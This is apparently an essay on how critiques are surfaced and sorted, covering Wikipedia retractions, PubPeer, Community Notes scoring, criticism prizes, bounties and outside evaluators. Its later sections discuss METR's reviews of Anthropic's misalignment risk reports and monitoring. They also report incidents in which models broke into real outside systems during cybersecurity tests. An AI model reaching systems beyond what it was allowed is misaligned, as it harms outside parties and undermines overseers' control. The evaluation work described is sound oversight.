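Retracted papers still cited on Wikipedia are a useful test of attention, because the journal has already announced the fault and any volunteer can fix the page in a few minutes. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,181 such citations on the English site. About 72% needed repair at some point. Editors had added most of these before the retraction, but about 20% of all the citations were added afterwards without warning readers that the paper had been retracted.

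The citations that needed repair stayed up for a median of 3.7 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning to the text. By October 2024, readers had viewed pages with uncorrected citations more than 250 million times, although many readers would never have reached the relevant sentence.

Editors made repairs sooner when people had tweeted more about the paper before its retraction, when the paper was free to read, and when a program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation. The program only adds a notice to the list of references, so a person still has to decide what to do about the sentence that relies on the paper. Its flags are helpful because they don't depend on whether the paper is interesting.

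Highly cited papers took longer to correct. Shi and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. *Retraction Models and Data* found the opposite among researchers, who cut back more on citing a retracted paper if it had been famous. This may be because researchers in a field hear about a famous retraction from colleagues, whereas a Wikipedia editor may see only a paper with thousands of citations.

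### Critics look where checking is easy

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Critics could make the same mistake by examining whatever is easiest to obtain. *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (Maddi, Monneau and colleagues, 2023) tested this on PubPeer. If critics go where access is easy, papers that are free to read should draw more comments than papers behind a paywall.

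At first this seemed to be true. Journals that make all their papers free were 33% more common among the journals with comments than among journals in general. But PubPeer's users mostly discuss medicine and biology, where free papers are more common anyway. Maddi and colleagues therefore compared papers within each field:

index for a field = (free share of commented papers) / (free share of all papers)

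The index is the percentage of commented papers in a field that are free, divided by the percentage of all papers in the field that are free. Its average across fields, giving more weight to fields with more commented papers, was 0.84. Free papers were therefore about 16% less common among papers with PubPeer comments than among all papers in their fields, so free access did not seem to attract critics.

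This doesn't show that critics examine all papers equally closely. Most people who can spot a faulty experiment probably work at institutions whose libraries pay for journals, and others use pirate sites, so a paywall may not stop many of them. Free papers might also have fewer faults, as Maddi and colleagues suggest, which could hide a tendency for critics to examine them more closely.

Maddi and colleagues also left out the most obvious example of easy checking on PubPeer. In 2016 someone used software to post comments there in bulk, and 47,633 papers had a comment only from that account. Excluding these papers made sense, since the study was about what human readers do. But they made up almost half of all the papers with comments, which shows how many comments one kind of check can produce once a program lets someone do it with almost no effort.

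Human critics may have a similar habit. Almost two-thirds of the PubPeer papers that Ortega and Delgado-Quirós classified had drawn complaints about manipulated data or images. Anyone who looks closely at a published paper can see a duplicated image, but the paper may show no sign that an experiment was badly run. Image manipulation is often a serious fault. But the number of complaints about each kind of fault partly depends on how easy that fault is to find, so these counts can't be used to work out which faults are most common.

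The comparison between free and paywalled papers is too reassuring when applied to AI companies. A determined critic can usually get a paywalled paper, but nobody outside a company can read a safety test it never published. Similarly, critics could not have objected to Claude Fable 5's hidden limit if Anthropic had left it out of the system card.

Suppose two companies each have 20 serious faults. One publishes enough for outsiders to see ten of them, and the other enough to see two. If critics find half of the visible faults and write one critique for each, they will publish five critiques of the open company and one of the secretive company. The open company will then appear five times worse, though the two are equally bad. Dividing the number of critiques by the length of each company's system card wouldn't fix this, because the faults outsiders can't see are in tests and decisions that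 the secretive company left out.

The open company may still be better off, because it has heard about five faults that it can now fix, while the secretive one has heard about only one. Whether openness benefits a company depends on how readers use the critiques. If customers and journalists only count them, each disclosure makes a company look worse than competitors that disclosed nothing. They would judge the two companies more fairly if they also checked what each had published on the same subject and treated a missing test result as a reason for doubt.

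## Sorting critiques by votes, prizes and paid checking

Counting critiques alone gives a quibble the same weight as a serious fault. Few organizations have the staff to check every complaint. Some communities have handed the sorting to voters, judges, paid checkers or reviewers. Most of these methods improve precision more than recall, because discarding weak critiques is easier than finding good ones that nobody noticed.

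### Votes on forums

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, users who have earned more points from past votes get stronger votes, and posts with high scores stay visible for longer. This sorts hundreds of posts within hours at almost no cost. But readers may upvote a critique because they think it is correct, because it is well written, or because they already disliked the organization.

In 2022 both sites began letting readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, so a careful comment can now rank highly even if most readers think it is wrong. That should help unpopular critiques, as long as people upvote good arguments against their own side. Neither vote measures how much harm is done by the fault a critique points out, and nobody seems to have tested whether higher-ranked critiques are more often correct.

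LessWrong users also vote on posts a second time. Each December they start a review of posts from the previous calendar year, in which they nominate posts, write reviews of them, and then vote. Each voter has a limited number of points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point and a vote of strength 9 uses 45, so nobody can give every post the strongest vote.

A year is long enough for a forecast to fail or for someone to find a mistake. For example, after titotal found a bug, the AI Futures Project took six months to publish how much fixing it had changed its forecast. Someone voting on the critique in the first week couldn't have known the size of that change.

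The second vote probably finds few good critiques that the first one missed, because people mostly nominate posts they remember, and those tend to be the ones that did well the first time. The voters also come from the same community as before, so if they share a blind spot, waiting a year may not remove it.

### The algorithm behind Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, deals with one-sided voting more directly. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X, then called Twitter, launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. The notes criticize posts rather than organizations,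 but no other system has had so many people sort so many critiques.

At first Twitter selected notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. A large group with one political outlook could therefore push through any note it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

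Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else. The last part multiplies the rater's position (f_u) by the note's position (f_n). If both are on the same side, the product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The software finds the values that best predict the ratings people gave, without anyone specifying who is on which side.

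X shows a note only if the note's own term reaches 0.40 and its position is less than 0.5 from the middle, along with some smaller conditions. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all the raters are equally generous, and each has a position of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ten people rate each of two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
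| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all raters who found it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's position | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right. It does so with 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, so most of the note's support comes from its position, and its own term is only 0.2. Both sides gave note B an average of 0.8, so its position is 0 and its own term is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The old 84% rule would have selected note A and rejected note B, but the new rule selects note B and rejects note A.

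That calculation leaves out a penalty that pulls each note's own term toward zero until enough ratings come in. Wojcik and colleagues included it because they valued precision over recall, writing that showing bad notes could hurt the community and Twitter's reputation. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty now has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that add nothing to the score. Note B's term falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 10/(10 + 9), or 0.26, so X would not show it yet. It would need about 36 ratings in total, all as good as its first ten.

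### How well the notes work

Twitter's own surveys supported the new rule. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this rule were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Twitter used the same survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so luck probably inflated the 41% figure slightly. In the next survey, which used a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction was 26%.

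Specialists judged 97.5% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. One of the researchers said the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation, so the result is very good evidence that volunteers can correct plain errors but weaker evidence about harder disputes.

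Recall is much worse. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful", while 87.1% were still waiting for more ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Many of the notes that X never shows are presumably bad, so these figures don't measure recall directly. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a more direct measure from an earlier study, which found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed one to users.

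A shortage of raters explains much of this. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 waiting notes that had met every other condition of the main algorithm. A third had good enough ratings but too few. Among the older notes in that third, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, so waiting longer would not have helped.

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set themselves. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried. If roughly 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people rate, and the accuracy of the vaccine notes suggests that X is far from this breakdown. But the simulation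 does show that the method depends heavily on having plenty of honest raters.

Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it. The delay varies widely. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a note took a mean of 21.7 hours to reach "helpful" status after someone wrote it, but a median of only 6.2. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note, and another 7.2 before raters reached a verdict.

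X could show more notes by requiring fewer ratings for each. Laprevotte designed a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. On past data, adding this rule to X's own would have published 39% more notes. People whom X had asked at random for ratings found the extra notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for X's own selection. With the added rule, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted instead of 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published instead of 4.0%.

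Claims that are hard to check are a problem for any version of the rule. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that as claims get harder to check, raters more often complain that notes are missing key points, but don't more often call them incorrect, biased or badly sourced. A note on a complicated claim can therefore fail because it can't give a neat, complete answer, even though nobody has found an error in it.

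Someone could apply the same algorithm to critiques of AI companies, where the two sides might be people who trust a company and people who don't. A complaint that both sides found helpful would probably be accurate. A day's delay would also matter less than for a viral post, because a company usually takes longer than that to change anything. But if only four people in the world can recognize a bug in a biological weapons test, a note about it will never get 36 informed ratings. The method would work best on faults that many people can judge, and critics already find those relatively easily.

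### The 2022 criticism contest

Prizes can pay for work that voters wouldn't do, such as rebuilding a complicated model to look for mistakes. In 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their own movement. It drew 341 entries, and 31 of them won a total of $120,000.

Judges cast nearly 800 votes, or just over two per entry. Every entry got at least two, and those that won $5,000 or more got at least four. Judges sat out some decisions in which they had a conflict of interest, and asked outside experts about some technical entries. They also decided that a few strong supporters could be enough for an entry to win, because they thought rewarding only what satisfied everyone would favor uncontroversial work. Community Notes makes the opposite choice, which makes sense because a false note shown to millions of people does harm, whereas a prize for a mistaken essay mostly wastes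 money.

The best-documented result came from an entry that won only $1,000. It challenged an estimate by GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms. The critics argued that the effect on people's later incomes fades over time. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, accounting for this fading reduced the total economic benefit by 60%. GiveWell agreed that the benefits should fade more in its model, and said that making the change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. It expected to change some future recommendations, and paid the critics another $20,000 for inspiring GiveWell's own contest.

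One of the top prizes, worth $25,000, also went to work on GiveWell by Alex Bates, who had rebuilt its model and complained that it didn't properly account for uncertainty. The judges admired the work but weren't sure that it should change which charities GiveWell recommended. GiveWell later published a plan for handling uncertainty, which the EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists as a follow-up. Bates may deserve some of the credit, but others had made the same complaint. Another top prize, worth $20,000, went to Jennifer Lin for a review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. One judge reported becoming less convinced by part of the forecast, but there seems to be no record of an organization changing its practice as a result of the review.

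The main objection was that the contest favored criticism its organizers would find comfortable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, praised the organizers for paying for public criticism at all, but worried that people would then think they had dealt with the deeper criticism he wanted when they hadn't. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought were built into the contest. Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000, suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to the movement, who might well have chosen different winners.

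The judges also gave Mowshowitz a prize, although many of them disagreed with him, so they didn't reward only flattery. But the prizes for Mowshowitz and Nielsen don't show that the judges rewarded uncomfortable criticism, because broad criticism can be comfortable too, as Scott Alexander's example of the psychiatrists suggests.

One losing entry, which 31 others beat, is stronger evidence for the objection. It argued that the movement had a conflict of interest over Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire then among its biggest donors. One judge thought it raised an important risk but hesitated to include it even in a personal list of entries that had missed out. In November 2022, weeks after the judges announced the results, Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The entry hadn't predicted this, and the judges had no way to investigate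 it. Still, it pointed toward what became one of the most damaging faults in the movement's history.

GiveWell made its own contest much narrower. Isabel Arjmand, who worked on it, explained that GiveWell wanted critiques that were fairly easy to evaluate and likely to affect its upcoming grants. GiveWell received 49 entries and was happy with their quality. An organization that asks only about its existing calculations will get few irrelevant answers, but it won't learn that it should have calculated something else. GiveWell was also slow to make changes. In January 2023 it was still working out what to alter, according to a comment under its *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022).

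### Twitter's bias bounty

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes. In 2021 Twitter tried paying outsiders to report bias, after a dispute about how it cropped photographs. To make previews the same size, its software predicted which part of an image people would look at and centered the crop there. In 2020 users posted images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview seemed to favor McConnell whichever end he was at, and many people ran their own tests.

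Users had suspected the same software of gender bias in January 2019. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) notes that this complaint got less attention than the one about race. That was even though some of the people who made it were computer scientists who knew about such algorithms, while few of those who complained about race did. The reason may have been that the gender complaint had no picture as striking as the one with Obama and McConnell.

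Twitter apologized, and in May 2021 it stopped using the software to crop photographs. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) credits this largely to the publicity. The bounty came afterwards, at the DEF CON hacker conference. Twitter published the code and invited people to find other kinds of harm in it. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that the software preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

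The bounty therefore found new faults in a product that Twitter had mostly abandoned. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a critic from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch complains that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm to scrutiny but not the ones that choose what people read and which ads they see. The Algorithmic Justice League pointed out that the people who first raised the problem got no reward or recognition. Twitter has not held another public bias bounty.

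A bounty can uncover a larger share of the problems in whatever it covers, since it pays people to look where they otherwise wouldn't, but the company still chooses what it covers. The AI Futures Project's bounty covered the forecast that had made the group famous, so it gave critics a much more useful target.

### Paying for errors in published papers

Researchers at the University of Bern run ERROR, a bounty program for science. It picks psychology papers for their importance and pays a reviewer to examine the data, code and text. Reviewers get a basic fee, plus a bonus that is larger for more serious errors, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. Authors also earn money if their work proves reliable.

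Choosing papers by importance should help reviewers find serious errors, because an error in a paper that many people rely on does more harm. Paying more for worse errors should also help. The basic fee means that reviewers are paid even if they find nothing, so they are less tempted to exaggerate a trivial mistake.

ERROR examines only papers whose authors agree to it because, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a thorough check needs full access to the data and code. But authors who suspect their results won't survive a check are the least likely to agree, so the program will probably miss many of the worst papers. If it finds few serious errors, readers can infer little from that about the rest of psychology.

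Finding an error doesn't guarantee a correction either, because the program can't make a journal issue one. In a case that Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel discussed in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the review found errors, but the journal's editor decided they didn't warrant a correction. The editor may have been right, if the errors didn't affect the conclusions.

### A conference track for refutations

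Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have even weaker ways to correct papers than journals do. The largest conferences generally can't retract a paper unless its authors agree, and they have no editors to attach a correction. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where critics could publish peer-reviewed papers about mistakes in earlier ones.

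They describe what happens without one. A researcher discovered that a paper claiming to beat a standard training method had set up the standard method badly. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because the field wouldn't value such a publication. When critics argue on social media, the outcome can depend on how many followers they have. A critique in the online journal *Distill* got 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized, so it was neglected even more than rebuttals in fisheries science are.

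Under the proposed rules, a critique would have to give strong evidence that reviewers could check. It would have to concern a central claim, method or assumption, and reviewers would reject nitpicking and complaints solely about credit. The tone would have to be professional, with no personal comments about the authors. Reviewers would also judge how influential the criticized paper was and how much the critique changed the field's understanding.

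The conference's process addresses severity more explicitly than any other described here. The conference would also attach each critique to the original paper, which might help because most people who cite a criticized paper have never seen the criticism. But a rule that favors influential targets sends critics to the papers that already get the most scrutiny, and a critique of a serious error in an obscure paper would have trouble getting accepted.

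Schaeffer and colleagues wrote an example submission. It examined a paper that a leading conference had picked for one of its prestigious talks. The paper was about min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the published evidence, ran new experiments with the paper's code, and concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's central claim. Among other problems, the original authors had left out some of their data from human judges. They had also made claims about how widely people used the method, which they removed after the critics questioned them.

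Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention critics of a method for making image recognition harder to fool who later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose giving the criticized authors a special role in the review, though not a veto. Those authors know the work best and have the strongest motive to find mistakes in the critique. They also have a motive to obstruct it, so an independent reviewer would still have to decide who was right.

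Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers of refutations are often indifferent to the paper under attack or have ties to its authors. This is their reply to skeptics who might say that good refutations already get into the main program and sometimes win awards. They point to NeurIPS, one of the biggest conferences, which created a separate track for datasets when it decided that ordinary reviewing served them badly.

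As of early December 2026, no major machine learning conference seems to have created a refutations track. Critics still have partial substitutes, such as public comments at one conference and a journal that accepts attempts to reproduce earlier results. A refutations track would cover only conference papers, not the system cards and safety frameworks that AI companies publish on their own websites.

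### Showing the target a draft

A critic can also improve a critique by sending it to the organization before publishing, as Omega and the Gender Shades auditors did.

The best argument for sharing a draft with the organization it criticizes is that the organization can quickly spot mistakes. Someone at the AI Futures Project could have taken a minute to correct titotal's mistaken charge about a missing number if they had seen the sentence before publication. A correction after publication reaches fewer people. Sharing also lets the organization prepare a reply, so that readers see both sides on the same day. It also gives the organization time to fix the fault, as early notice of Gender Shades probably did for IBM.

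But sharing a critique before publication takes time and can put the critic at risk. An organization that has seen the critique can ask for repeated delays, pressure the critic's sources, or call a lawyer. Legal threats closed Paul Brookes's blog about suspicious images. A volunteer who has to negotiate with a company's communications staff may give up. The organization may also leave important charges unanswered, as Redwood did with some of Omega's.

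A strict rule that critics must share drafts can easily raise precision but lower recall. Suppose people are about to publish ten critiques, of which six are right about a serious fault and four are mistaken. The rule stops three of the mistaken ones but also discourages two of the good ones. Four of the five published critiques are then right, so precision rises from 60% to 80%, but the public hears about four serious faults instead of six.

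Sharing a draft critique with its target makes most sense when the target knows the relevant facts better than the critic and the critic has little to fear. It matters less when the critique rests on public documents. With Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, for example, a week of private discussion would have left researchers using weakened answers for another week. When accusations come from current staff, a critic can often check individual facts without sending the whole draft, which might reveal who had talked. A short, fixed deadline limits how long an organization can stall.

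The criticism contest gave one prize to a critique that Nuño Sempere had shown only to the organization concerned. The judges accepted that secrecy would lead to a better outcome in that case, but they encouraged Sempere to report within 12 months on how the organization had responded, or to publish the critique if it hadn't addressed the main points. The possibility of publication kept some of the pressure that public criticism creates. But outsiders couldn't read the critique, so they had to trust the judges that it deserved a prize.

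### Using AI to look for errors

Language models can read far more papers than volunteers can, so they could help find faults that no person has looked for. SPOT, a benchmark from May 2025, tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only 6% of the errors it reported were among the known ones, though some of the others may have been real but unrecorded.

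Later that year a team including James Zou of Stanford built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI venues. It looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that didn't match the text. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. Models have since improved a great deal, so both results probably understate what a checker could do now.

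The second result looks far better than the first partly because it counted any genuine mistake, and most of those the checker found were minor. The checker's precision for serious faults alone was much lower than 83%. An author who is sent six valid but trivial corrections for every paper may stop reading before reaching a serious one. Such a checker also works only from the text of a document, so it can detect that two numbers in a system card disagree, but not that a company left out a failed test.

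Community Notes data suggests that when AI writes critiques and people still have to judge them, the judging may not keep up. X has allowed AI note writers since July 2025. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. AI writers may not account for all of the extra notes.

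## Outside experts with access to the company

If a document leaves out a failed test, neither a person nor a program can discover the failure by reading it. The AI Safety Index had the same problem, because its experts graded companies on public material and survey answers. Bounties help find faults only in what a company chooses to open to outsiders. To find the other faults, someone has to read the company's internal records or question its staff.

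A company that gives outside experts access gets powers over them that it doesn't have over an ordinary critic. For example, titotal chose to examine the AI 2027 forecast, ran code that the forecasters had published, and needed nobody's permission to post the results. With inside access, the company usually invites the reviewer and decides what they may see, and their agreement may let it cut passages or block publication. Neither kind of critic can normally force the company to act on a complaint. But a company that invited the reviewer and opened its files will find it harder to say that the reviewer doesn't understand its work.

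### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, or unintended behavior by the models, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misbehavior.

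Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), staff members of the evaluation group METR, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its evidence, not the underlying records.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

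It may seem odd to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, but the reasoning holds up. In simplified form, the risk is a product of three chances:

chance of catastrophe = (chance the model is misaligned) × (chance it is then capable enough) × (chance the safeguards then fail)

If the middle number were 1%, a figure invented for this example, the risk couldn't exceed 1%, even if the model were certainly misaligned and the safeguards always failed. If a later model raised that number to 50%, the risk could be anything from almost nothing to 50%, depending on the other two chances, for which METR thought the evidence was weak. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and can't safely be extended to their successors. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models get larger.

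The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read all 186 public pages would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, even an unused veto can influence a review, because a reviewer who wants to publish may choose milder words from the start. There is no sign that this happened here, but outsiders wouldn't see it if it had.

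Anthropic had announced a larger change five days before the review came out. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six people received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

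The published review can't have caused this change in practice, because Anthropic's chief executive had already committed the company to embedded evaluators in September. But if Anthropic acts on the review's specific criticisms, its next risk report should contain better evidence about misalignment and a franker public description of its monitoring.

### Earlier reviews and their recommendations

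The arrangement began as a trial run in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2025) had seen drafts with and without redactions, and had obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result, so some of the reviewers' influence came before publication and never appeared as a public dispute.

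METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, but METR read them, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). They disagreed mainly over how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. METR reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one (METR, 2026).

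In May, METR criticized Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

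METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests, which suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any of those fields.

METR again expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. In this updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A miscounted answer can be corrected in a minute, but a larger survey with better questions takes much longer to run, and editing the old report could not supply its results.

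METR had also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning measures that would show research speeding up before AI could do all of it. By August, Anthropic's private report included at least one, and METR could calculate a figure from it. Anthropic may have been following the recommendation, or it may have planned to include the indicator anyway.

The deeper disagreement lasted at least until October, when METR had much the same doubt as in March about whether Anthropic's tests would detect a misaligned model. Anthropic may not have tried hard enough, or nobody may know how to build a sufficiently sensitive test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, takes something like the second view. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. If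 she is right, the company may be unable to fix this fault soon, even if a reviewer points it out repeatedly.

### A fault found while preparing for review

Giving an outside reviewer access to a company can help even before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

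In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No outside critic could have pointed to the missing transcripts, because no outsider knew they existed. The cause of the discovery is unusually clear, since Anthropic itself says that staff found them while preparing material for METR. The company might have found them later on its own, but it had already finished its search and published the results.

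### More access and more redactions

METR published its first work under the new terms on November 5. It had received the private version of the August risk report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

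The private report explains part of the difference. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

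Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so a fact-checker might well have passed it, but the sentence left out the uncertainty. A critic needed both versions to notice this fault.

However, the public learned less about METR's reasons than about its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

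| | Ordinary public critic | METR, October 20 | METR, November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | The critic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What the reviewer saw | Public material | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | None | Could veto or redact anything | Could redact private information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

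The terms improved between the two dates, but the later publication had far more redactions. A reviewer who has seen how a company trains its models has many more secrets to reveal than one who has seen only its polished report. Deeper access may therefore make a reviewer's verdict more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

Cotra thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that readers can tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. Published evidence also helps other companies copy safety methods that work, which they struggle to do from vague descriptions. She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. But if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

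### OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators

Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the safety of OpenAI's models. But the pilot program the company announced in November 2026 appeared to offer much more restricted access, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Employee-level access can mean very different things. An employee in the sales department can't normally read training code, while one on the safety team may see nearly everything. A promise of such access means little until the company says which employees it has in mind and whether evaluators may look for files themselves or must ask for each one. Anthropic at least specified its own risk assessment team as the comparison.

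Altman's statement was a promise, the third rung on the ladder of outcomes. The pilot is a change in practice, but a smaller one than OpenAI promised. It may grow, since companies often start such programs cautiously. METR's access to Anthropic, for example, expanded over about a year. In 2025 METR received drafts and answers to questions, and in October 2026 it had desks and company laptops.

OpenAI had also worked with METR before, answering a checklist in 2025 about how it had built and tested GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. A checklist takes little work and reveals few secrets, but it works only if the company answers honestly and the reviewer asks the right questions. The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed would not have appeared on a checklist, because the staff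 filling it in didn't know about them.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

These arrangements are private agreements that each company negotiates for itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes replacing them with something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would have secure access to private information and would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

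The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI in general.
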